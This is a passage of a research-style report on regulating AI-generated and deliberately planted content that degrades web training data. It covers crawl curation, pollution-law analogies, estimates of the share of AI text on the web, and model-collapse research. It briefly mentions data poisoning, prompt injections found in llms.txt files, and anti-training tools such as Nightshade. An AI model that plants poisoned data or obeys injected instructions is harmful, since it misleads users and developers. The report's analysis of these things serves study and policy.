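# Regulating Diffuse Pollution of the Web Data That AI Systems Train On

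## The web as a shared training resource, and what pollutes it

Companies and research groups that build large AI models train them mostly on text and images from the public web. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word across trillions of words, and the web is the largest supply of words that anyone can collect. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, a growing share of that supply has come from models rather than people. Some publishers also post false material to mislead readers or distort what models learn. Later models train on all of it, and hardly any of the millions of publishers pay for the damage.

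Environmental law has dealt for decades with this kind of damage, where many small releases spoil a shared resource. Its tools include liability, permits, taxes and cleanup funds. Whether any of them suits web data depends on how a page reaches a model, who published the page and how the harm builds up.

### From web page to training data

Someone publishes a page, such as a news article, a forum reply or a product description, and an automated program called a crawler later visits the address and saves a copy. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, but the best-documented source of web data is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly releases public snapshots of the web. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawler collected 2.10 billion pages between June 2 and June 18, from 33.6 million registered domains (names such as example.org).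 About 479 million of the addresses were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, which made up more than three quarters of the snapshot.

A raw snapshot is too full of menus, advertising, spam and repeats to train on, so developers run it through a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters that turns a crawl into a dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a typical one. The developers started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the text, threw out documents with heavy internal repetition or common spam phrases, and used a small classifier to keep only documents containing English. They then removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated filler text. After that, they could sort the remaining documents by topic and quality, and train the model on the better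 ones more than once.

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training on it. The developers of *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset made from twelve years of snapshots, cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies. A blocklist of spam and adult sites removed only about 5 percent of the remaining documents. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a longer sequence of processing steps that reduced 99 snapshots to about 6.4 billion documents.

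The finished dataset is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from general data before its developers refine its behaviour. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's web data ran up to October 2025 and the report appeared in April 2026, so a page can be published and used to train a finished model within about six months.

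Most of these filters test a page's form, such as its language, repetitiveness, and similarity to other pages. A fluent, original page in English will usually pass, whether a person or a model wrote it. The JoyAI developers also used models to score documents for factual accuracy and other qualities.

Developers in 2026 still train on crawl snapshots from 2013, so a bad page that enters this year's crawl may turn up in new datasets long after its owner has deleted it. Because snapshots don't change, the old ones also remain free of chatbot text.

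### A commons that copying does not use up

A commons is a resource that many people can use and no single owner controls. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, applied the idea to the public material that models learn from and warned that the models may degrade it. Writers define this commons differently. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, count only material in the public domain or under an open licence, together with the communities that look after it. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, also include online news sites and Reddit. For training, the relevant resource is the data commons, which is wider still and covers everything a crawler can reach, whatever its licence. No one owns all of it, although individual pages have owners and are often under copyright.

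Training on web text does not use it up, unlike grazing in the usual story of a ruined commons, where herders put too many sheep on a shared pasture and the grass runs out. A thousand developers can train on the same encyclopedia article and leave it unchanged. Crawling does put a load on the servers, which adds to the host's costs. Noroozian and colleagues report that crawlers account for 65 percent of the most expensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia.

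Poor pages added by one publisher lower the quality of the web's text for every later user, because all users draw on the same stock. A fall in good contributions has a similar effect, because poor pages then make up a larger share of new text. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which activity fell by 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available.

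### Pipes and fields

Suppose a town takes its drinking water from a river. Upstream, a paper mill discharges waste through a pipe, and several hundred farms spread fertiliser that the rain washes off their fields. The town has to pay for extra water treatment, and neither the mill nor the farmers share the bill. Economists call such a cost an externality: it falls on people who had no part in the decision, so those who make the decision have little reason to count it. (An externality can also be a benefit, as when one farmer's drainage keeps a neighbour's land dry.)

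The mill's pipe is a point source, a single outlet that an inspector can find, meter and put under a permit. The farms are a diffuse source, also called a nonpoint source, because they make many small releases whose separate contributions nobody can measure at reasonable cost. The town can measure the nitrate in the water at its own intake, which gives it the ambient quality of the river. It can use that reading to judge how bad the water is, but not to identify whose fertiliser is in it.

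Model developers and the people who use their models bear the harm when web data is polluted. A publisher who fills a site with machine-written articles keeps the advertising revenue and pays nothing for any damage to the next model trained on them. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, treat this as a social dilemma. Each person gains by using AI, but its output feeds back into training, and in their mathematical model this can leave everyone worse off. The size of the loss depends on how strong a reason people have to do the task without AI and how severely the feedback damages later models.

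Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, offer a reason why poor content in particular should multiply. They assume that AI readily replaces human labour in making low-quality content but mainly assists it in making high-quality content. Write r for the price of AI, and c_L and c_H for the cost of producing a unit of low- and high-quality content. Their assumption then leads to

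|∂ log c_L / ∂ log r| > |∂ log c_H / ∂ log r|

When AI gets 10 percent cheaper, the cost of poor content falls by a larger percentage than the cost of good content, so publishers make more poor content. This conclusion depends on the assumption that cheaper AI lowers the cost of poor content proportionally more, which becomes less plausible as models take over more skilled work.

Some web pollution has an identifiable source, much like the discharge from a mill's pipe. One example is a company that runs a chain of machine-written news sites under its own domains. Much of the rest resembles run-off. It comes from scattered travel guides and product reviews by people who keep no record of which sentences a model wrote. A domain name is not enough to identify the source, since one forum can carry the posts of millions of people.

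A fairly small number of companies run the most popular chatbots. They can count every word their models produce but not how many of those words reach a public page, just as a fertiliser manufacturer knows how many tonnes it sold but not how many are in the river. For models that anyone can download and run privately, even the total output is unknown.

### Two pollutants

Synthetic content is text, images or other material that an AI model generated or substantially edited. Most of it is published with no intent to affect training. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) collected examples such as fake travel guides on Amazon, videos aimed at children, and almost entirely machine-written news sites funded by advertising. They also cite a finding that the pages machine-translated into less widely used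 languages tend to be the lower-quality ones. A single such page has almost no effect on a model, but large amounts of synthetic content can cause model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity in models trained on the output of earlier models.

Whether synthetic content pollutes depends on how much there is and what else arrives with it. Fertiliser is similar, being useful on a field but harmful in a river above a certain concentration. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) is a theoretical study of models that train repeatedly on mixtures of real and synthetic data. Its main result is that they can keep improving, even where synthetic content is common, as long as enough good original content keeps coming in. Developers also make synthetic data on purpose and train on it with good results. Much new writing combines human and machine work, so it is neither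 wholly original nor wholly synthetic.

The other pollutant is false content that someone plants to mislead. It may target people, as in the influence operations that Chan and colleagues expect political groups to run with language models, and crawlers then collect the lies along with everything else. It may also target a model through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how a model trained on it behaves.

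Publishers already write for machine readers. Common Crawl examined 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file that websites offer to language models, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. They target models in use rather than in training, but the motive of the people who write them is close to that of people who poison training data.

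Some people tamper with training data defensively. Noroozian and colleagues mention Glaze and Nightshade, tools that make content unusable for AI training, as one way creators resist having their work taken. A rule against planting misleading data would also apply to these artists unless it exempted them.

The first pollutant is defined by how a page was made and the second by why someone posted it, so propaganda written by a chatbot is both. The distinction still matters for regulation. A publisher who only wants cheap articles may respond to a small charge or a labeling rule, but someone planting lies will hide the source and ignore the rule. A false page could be either kind, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, language models produce falsehoods even for users with the best intentions.

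### From privacy law to training data

The comparison between data and pollution predates chatbots and began with privacy. Hirsch (2006), in *Protecting the Inner Environment*, likened the information economy's effect on privacy to the smokestack economy's effect on the environment, and adapted strategies from environmental regulation to protect privacy. Hirsch (2013), in *Glass House Effect*, used oil-spill law as a model for data breaches. US law had raised the liability limits for spills and required double hulls on new tankers, and spills had fallen. In *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, Hirsch compared users' trust to a fishery, which renews itself under moderate use but collapses if every company takes all it can.

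Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, proposed that anyone planning mass surveillance should first publish an analysis of its effects, modelled on the environmental impact statement that US law has required for some projects since 1969. Froomkin disagreed with Hirsch about the commons, because any number of observers can copy and use what they see of a person in public without using it up, and thought "externality" was a more exact term. The same objection applies to copying web text, but it is weaker for adding text, which changes what the next user finds.

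Both scholars were concerned mainly with harm to the people being observed, while *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) examines harm to everyone else. When the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' workouts, clusters of activity in remote places revealed US military sites. This harmed national security, whether or not the users minded the loss of their own privacy.

Ben-Shahar argued that private law fails against such harms for the reasons it had failed against industrial pollution:

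- Contracts fail because the user and the company who strike the bargain bear little of the cost.
- Lawsuits fail because victims cannot trace a delayed injury to one leak, courts struggle to price it, and a distorted election injures no plaintiff in particular.
- Disclosure rules fail because reading a privacy notice does little for anyone when the harm comes from what all users do together.

Ben-Shahar instead proposed public regulation with three instruments. Quantity limits would restrict what data companies may collect and how they may use it. A tax would put a price on collecting personal data. Companies that leak data would be liable for the full cost to society and would have to carry insurance to cover it.

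Ben-Shahar's pollutant is personal data, meaning information about identifiable people that companies collect, misuse or let escape. It often does harm because it is accurate. The pollutants of the data commons are public from the start, need not concern any identifiable person, and do harm because they are false or because they crowd out the variety of human writing. Personal data also leaks out of a company's database, while synthetic and planted content enters a stock that everyone shares. The distinction holds even in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Ben-Shahar's pollution there was the use of the database to target political lies, whereas the lies themselves would pollute the data commons.

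The difference affects the remedies. Ben-Shahar doubted that a cleanup fund made sense for leaked data, because nobody can make leaked information secret again, but a developer can leave a bad web page out of the next dataset.

From 2023, work by Huang and Siddarth and by Chan and colleagues applied the idea to the quality of the commons itself. By the time of *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), "data pollution" could mean AI output that contaminates training sets, with no reference to personal data. Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026), in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, looked to water law, which in many countries has moved from property rights towards permissions to deal with effects on a whole ecosystem.

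Much of this newer literature is mainly about readers and only secondarily about training. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), for instance, treats human attention as the threatened resource, because each extra machine-made item makes everything else harder to find. Developers, unlike readers, can discard billions of documents automatically, so a policy that makes sense for attention may do little for training data.

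### Five properties that decide which tool fits

Liability and permits work only if someone can identify the source of the pollution. The owner of a commercial content site usually leaves a trail of registrations and advertising accounts, while a person planting false content takes care not to. An ordinary user who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a forum may be identifiable, but finding them may not be worth the cost.

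Limits and charges also require someone to measure the discharge. A regulator who wants to tax synthetic pages must be able to tell them from human ones, and writing that mixes the two has no obvious unit to count. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* describes how creators may submit AI output in bulk to enlarge their share when a platform pays for training data without a reliable detector, so that the payment makes the pollution worse. Where nobody can measure individual discharges, a regulator can measure ambient quality instead, as the town does at its intake.

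The best way to regulate pollution depends largely on how harm grows with the number of polluting pages. If each additional page does a little more harm, a charge per page can roughly match it. If harm stays low up to some level and then climbs steeply, a firm cap is safer. If a handful of pages can do all the damage, neither will help much, since a 90 percent cut in the total may leave those pages in place.

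The choice between prevention and cleanup depends partly on whether anyone can undo the damage. An owner can delete a live page and a developer can filter a stored one, although copies persist in old snapshots. A trained model is harder to repair. Noroozian and colleagues see no effective way to remove content from a model once its developers have released the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Cleanup money therefore does the most good when it is spent before training.

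The last property is who can prevent the harm with the least money and effort. This may be someone other than the person who caused it, since a town may spend less on a treatment plant than on inspecting every field. For synthetic content, the candidates are the company whose model wrote the text, the publisher who knows how it was made, the platform that hosts it and the developer who later filters it. Volunteers who edit an encyclopedia in a minority language are poor candidates, because they have little time to check facts and convincing machine-written errors take a long time to check. Planted content has fewer candidates. The company behind a chatbot may know that its model wrote a paragraph, but often only the person who posted it knows that it was meant to deceive.

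## How much AI-written text is on the web, and who puts it there

In 2026, several teams tried to measure how much AI-generated content is on the web. Their estimates range from a tenth of web pages to half of new articles.

### Four measurements

The broadest estimate is that 23.6 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, for which Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages in all languages and adjusted the results for the detectors' mistakes. The pages came from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2019. Each had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excluded login screens, menus and single short posts. The estimated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after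 that.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, arrived at a much lower figure. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through Open Pangram, a freely available detector that Visokay and colleagues also used. The detector flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. Of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35 percent. However, Pew cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and that they are not a random subset of the web.

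In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new material. They took monthly samples of English pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps copies of the web, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph from one page per site. By mid-2025, a commercial version of the AI-text detector Pangram classed about 35 percent of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

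The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies get found in search engines and chatbots. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), the firm ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. Mostly AI-written articles made up 36 percent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after two years. The share has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

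| Study | What it counts | Languages | Latest date | AI share | Adjusted for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500 or more characters of text | All | August 2026 | 23.6% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages | English | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages since ChatGPT | English | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites, one page each | English | May 2025 | 35% | No |
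| Graphite | New articles | English | March 2026 | 50% | No |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether they include old pages or only new ones. A snapshot of the whole web includes many pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all written by people, so the AI-written share is lower than it is among new pages. Pew's two figures, 10 percent of all pages and 35 percent of recent dated ones, come from the same snapshot.

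This also means that the AI share of the whole web can keep rising after the AI share of new articles has levelled off. Suppose that 10 percent of all pages contain AI text, and that each year new pages replace a fifth of the total, half of them containing AI text. The overall share then rises to 18 percent after one year and about 24 percent after two, and keeps rising more slowly towards 50 percent. Graphite's plateau is therefore consistent with the growth that Visokay and colleagues found. Slower growth before 2025 is also unsurprising, because the AI share of new articles was still climbing then. Graphite also studied only articles, and AI use may still be spreading on other pages, such as product pages.

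Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17.0 percent of pages with no English. They are less sure of the non-English figure because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of the AI text in their non-English test set, and that text came from 2023 models. Their estimates of the non-English share ranged from 13 to 18 percent, depending on the version of their statistical model.

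Pew sampled only English pages, which makes its low figure harder to explain. The figure is lower partly because Pew kept short pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues set a 500-character minimum that removed 42 percent of everything Common Crawl had captured. They calculated that, without this minimum, Open Pangram would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of English pages, which is closer to Pew's 10 percent but still above it. Open Pangram gives each text a score, and the two teams also chose different cut-offs for counting a text as AI. Pew chose one that matched the results of Pangram's commercial product, while Visokay and colleagues chose one that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written test texts.

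The samples of new material are also biased. Dolezal and colleagues sampled one page per site, so a small blog counted as much as a national newspaper. This probably raised their figure, since AI text is more common on small sites. Graphite included only pages with article markup, tags that publishers add largely for search engines, so its sample favours publishers seeking search traffic.

The studies also differ in whether they count text that a person wrote and a model revised. Visokay and colleagues, Pew, and Dolezal and colleagues all included it, whereas Graphite looked for articles that were mainly AI-written. The choice of detector can unintentionally determine whether a study counts such text. On a set of texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent, while Binoculars, which looks for text that is unusually predictable to language models, flagged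 34 percent.

### Correcting for detector error

Researchers describe a detector's two kinds of mistake with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it does not flag. If specificity is 99 percent, the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written pages, which is its false-positive rate.

Write p for the true share of AI pages, f for the share that the detector flags, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flagged pages consist of the AI pages it caught and the human pages it got wrong:

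f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the true share, a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Pew's figures for .com pages show how it works. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Open Pangram flagged 1.09 percent of .com pages in the first half of the year and 1.04 percent in the second. If people wrote all of those pages, the false-positive rate was about 1.07 percent and specificity was 0.9893. In the 2026 samples it flagged 9.35 percent. Sensitivity has to be an assumption, because nobody knows which pages on the open web are really AI-written. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72 percent of the AI text in RAID, a standard test collection, so take Se to be 0.72. Then

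p = (0.0935 + 0.9893 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.9893 − 1) = 0.0828 / 0.7093 ≈ 0.117

After correcting for the detector's errors, about 11.7 percent of .com pages would contain AI text. This is somewhat more than the detector flagged, because the AI pages it misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags. The estimate would be 8.4 percent if the detector caught every AI page and 16.9 percent if it caught only half, which is possible if text from newer models is harder to detect.

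Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5 percent of .com pages are AI-written. For missed detections alone to explain the gap between this figure and the one from Pew's data, Open Pangram would have to detect only about 29 percent of AI pages, far fewer than it did in any of their English tests. Detector error therefore probably explains less of the gap than the choice of pages and the cut-off do.

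Estimating the AI share of a set of pages requires a false-positive rate measured on the same kind of page. Open Pangram flagged 0.76 percent of .gov pages in Pew's 2026 samples, or about five of 669. Correcting that figure with the .com false-positive rate gives an AI share below zero. In their own pre-2022 snapshots, Visokay and colleagues found that the detector wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of English .edu pages, 5.2 percent of English .com pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. Their statistical model estimates the AI share together with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

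A harder problem is that a detector's error rates can change. If it flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, AI text may have spread, or the detector may have become worse at recognising human writing. Visokay and colleagues assumed that their detector's accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then held steady. On that assumption, the August 2026 estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent when they varied the rest of the model. When they instead let the false-positive rate drift continuously, in a pilot run on part of the data, the estimate ranged from 9 to 22 percent. The rise since 2022 is well established, but the figure of "about 24 percent" depends on the assumption that accuracy changed only once.

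Sensitivity is also falling for some detectors. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) developed a way to classify whole websites by running Binoculars on 15 pages from each. It misclassified only 0.12 percent of the human-written sites in their tests. When they built new test sites with models released in 2026, it detected none of the sites from GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models. Pangram's commercial detector still caught all of the new sites they tried it on, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

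These corrections work for averages but not for individual pages. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5 percent of sites are mostly AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Even if the detector catches every AI site, about one accusation in six is false. A regulator could correct a national estimate for that error but could not tell whether a particular publisher had been falsely accused. As with the river, the ambient quality of the web is therefore easier to measure than any one publisher's discharge.

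### Who publishes it

Most of the growth in AI text has come from small, obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a domain. The two lowest tiers contain 99 percent of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, and account for 78.8 percent of the increase in AI text between December 2021 and August 2026.

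The same two tiers contribute most of the growth mainly because they hold 70.5 percent of all the pages. AI use has also grown faster in them, by 24 percentage points against 16 in the other four tiers. Even among the few hundred most central domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text by August 2026, compared with 27.5 percent in the lowest tier.

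Government and university sites have changed much less. In August 2026, 5.8 percent of .gov pages and 6.1 percent of .edu pages contained AI text, compared with 14.6 percent of .org pages and 29.5 percent of .com pages. The gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and how well linked the sites are.

He and Govindan found that 20.9 percent of the sites that first appeared in their sample between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, a figure they regard as a minimum. The main motive seems to be money. Across all years, 79.6 percent of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. Many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, while personal sites were rarely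 mostly machine-written. The mostly machine-written sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, so their owners appear to earn from one-off visits.

Graphite suspects that the share of AI articles stopped growing because they rank poorly in search results. A study by He and Govindan found little sign of this on Bing, where a mostly machine-written site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8 percent of 10,000 how-to searches. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as other sites.

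Some of the publishers have been around for years. A study by He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that the later text looked clearly more machine-written on 14 percent of them. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. Other domains have changed hands or purpose. CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on topics from the weather to tattoos. An old domain name with a good reputation is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the site's current text.

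### How diffuse the pollution is

On this evidence, most synthetic content fits the description of diffuse pollution. It comes from tens of millions of domains, and those in the two lowest tiers typically have between 9 and 28 pages each in a snapshot. Testing costs about a dollar a site at commercial prices, so a government could afford to test a great many sites, but most small ones have too little suitable text to judge. Only 9 percent of the 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan sampled had the 15 pages of English prose that their method needs.

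Some exceptions are large enough to matter. He and Govindan traced 18 sites to a single advertising account, so one person or company collects the revenue. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites carry more than 290,000 posts. This looks much more like point-source pollution than diffuse pollution, and the advertising account gives a regulator a place to start. Another group of 32 sites shared the same code, carried no advertising, and linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

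About 17 percent of the mostly machine-written sites that used Google's AdSense advertising service shared an account with another site in the sample. The proportion that share an owner could be higher, because an owner can open several accounts and the sample covers only a small part of the web.

A regulator could also concentrate on the better-connected part of the web. The top four tiers contain about 1 percent of the domains in Common Crawl's link data, or roughly 900,000, and account for the remaining fifth or so of the increase. That would make enforcement easier, but it would still involve many domains, and most of the growth would continue elsewhere.

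By contrast, only a few companies supply the models and tools, and a change by one of them can affect many sites. A detection method developed by He and Govindan recognised nearly all of the test sites they made in 2025 with the AI builder from Wix, a company that sells website-building software. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the method recognised none of 67 new test sites. Wix had changed how detectable its customers' AI text was, probably without most of them noticing.

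A rule for model providers, such as a requirement to watermark text as their models produce it, could have a similar reach. But it would miss publishers who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

### What happens to quality

Calling synthetic content "pollution", as this report has so far, assumes that it makes the web worse. Dolezal and colleagues tested this assumption by checking whether several measures of quality changed from month to month along with the share of AI text in their samples.

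The study found that pages were more alike in meaning in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47. AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than human-written pages were, but both groups were still very varied. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between two pages was 0.070 for AI text and 0.053 for human text.

The tone also became more cheerful, and the average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high for AI text as for human text. Some of this may be due to who publishes AI text, since a plumbing company's website is likely to sound upbeat and resemble other plumbing companies' websites whether a person or an AI wrote it. The study did not separate the effect of AI from the effect of more commercial pages.

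Factual accuracy did not detectably fall. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence for or against them. The share of false claims was not significantly linked to the amount of AI text, although about three quarters of the Americans surveyed believed that AI was making errors more common online. But the test covered at most 250 articles, five per annotator, or about eight for each of the 33 monthly samples. It would probably have detected a large rise in errors, but could easily have missed a modest one.

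The researchers also found no significant change in how uniform writing style was, which they measured by comparing three-character sequences in different texts. This is a crude test of style, and Bestvater and colleagues did find changes in habits typical of chatbots. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent.

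"Pollution" is therefore a doubtful word for any single synthetic page. A plumber's AI-written guide to frozen pipes may be accurate and useful, and these results give no reason to think that removing it would improve the web. The loss of variety comes from large numbers of such pages together, so a regulator concerned about it would need to assess the mixture rather than individual pages. Even the mixture counts as polluted only if a less varied web leaves readers, or the models that train on it, worse off.

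## What training on model output does to later models

A model trained on a less varied web may produce less varied text. If that text goes back onto the web, the next model learns from an even narrower sample. Researchers largely agree on how this loop works but disagree about how much it will harm models that also train on plenty of human writing.

### Why rare cases vanish first

In the simplest version of the loop, a developer trains a model on a set of human-made examples and uses it to generate a new set of the same size. The next model trains only on the generated set and generates a third set, and so on.

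Suppose the original training set holds 1,000 sentences about birds, drawn at random from a much larger body of writing. If one sentence in a thousand in that larger body mentions the kakapo, a rare parrot, the chance that the set omits it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For a bird mentioned in one sentence in a hundred, the chance is about 0.004 percent. A model that copies the frequencies in its training set will never write about a bird missing from that set, and neither will any later model trained only on its output.

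A bigger set still loses items, but rarer ones. An item that should appear once on average has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing, whether the set holds a thousand sentences or a trillion. On the web, such an item might be a fact that appears on only one small site.

In a simple loop where each model only resamples the previous model's output, a lost item cannot return, so the number of different items can never rise. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, without new data, this loop must end with a single item repeated forever. The chance that a particular item is the one left equals its share of the original data. The researchers call the loss of rare cases "early model collapse". In "late model collapse", the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

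Unlike a model that only copies frequencies, real language models give some probability to sentences that weren't in their training data, so their output can include made-up birds as well as omit real ones. A model may also be too simple to represent everything in the data, and training may not find the best fit. According to Shumailov and colleagues, these other errors can either offset the sampling loss or add to it.

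### The shrinking bell curve

The same loss is easy to calculate for data that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Call its variance, a measure of spread, σ². A researcher draws M samples and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄:

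s² = (1/M) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, because their own mean is by definition at their centre. Their average squared distance from the true mean is σ². To get the distance from x̄, subtract the squared gap between the two means, which averages σ²/M. The expected fitted variance is therefore

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/M = (1 − 1/M) × σ²

The next generation draws its samples from the fitted curve, so the same factor applies again. After n generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × σ². With 100 samples and 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × σ², or about 37 percent of the original.

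A fall of this size affects rare values far more than common ones. If the centre of the curve doesn't move, the share of output within one original standard deviation of it rises from 68 to 90 percent. The share more than two original standard deviations away falls from 4.6 to about 0.09 percent.

The 37 percent is an average over many repetitions of the whole process. In a typical run the variance falls to about 13 percent, but a few runs in which it grows pull the average up. Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M, which removes the expected shrinkage. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with this correction, the variance falls to zero in the long run. This happens because random errors compound. For example, a 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves the variance at 75 percent of its starting value.

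The speed of the drift depends heavily on the sample size. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, a hundred generations remove only about 0.01 percent of the expected variance. Increasing the sample size each generation can also stop the drift. One example in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses a slightly biased estimate. In that example, the fit stays close to the truth if the sample size grows faster than the square of the generation number, but growth between linear and quadratic is too slow.

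### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a collection of Wikipedia text, wikitext2. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next generation on the artificial one. They ran each experiment five times.

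The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to real text. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 115 on wikitext2. When the researchers kept none of the original text after the first generation, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. This was still far below 115, so later models had learned much of the task. When each generation's training data included a random tenth of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

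The text got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a flawed but relevant paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but they also produced some that it would never have written. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

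The paper made model collapse widely known, but its set-up differs from how companies train large models. The harsher version of the experiment discarded all human text after one generation. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of picking words at random in proportion to their probability. This favours common phrasing even before any sampling loss. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why this matters. When a model strongly favours its most probable outputs, repeated training can narrow its output to a few of them, even if each round adds a limited amount of outside data.

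### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Existing web data remains available when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training successive models on model output. In one, each model's output replaced the previous training set. In the other, the researchers added each model's output to the original data and all earlier output.

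In one experiment, researchers trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting from a set of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, error on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next. When the output was added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. The growing sets were also larger, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers also tried fully synthetic sets that grew at the same rate. Models trained on those still got worse, though more slowly than when output replaced the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the effect of keeping the starting data but does not test human writing directly.

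A mathematical example explains the result. Each generation fits a linear rule with d coefficients to data with random noise of variance σ², and T new data points arrive per generation. After n generations, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

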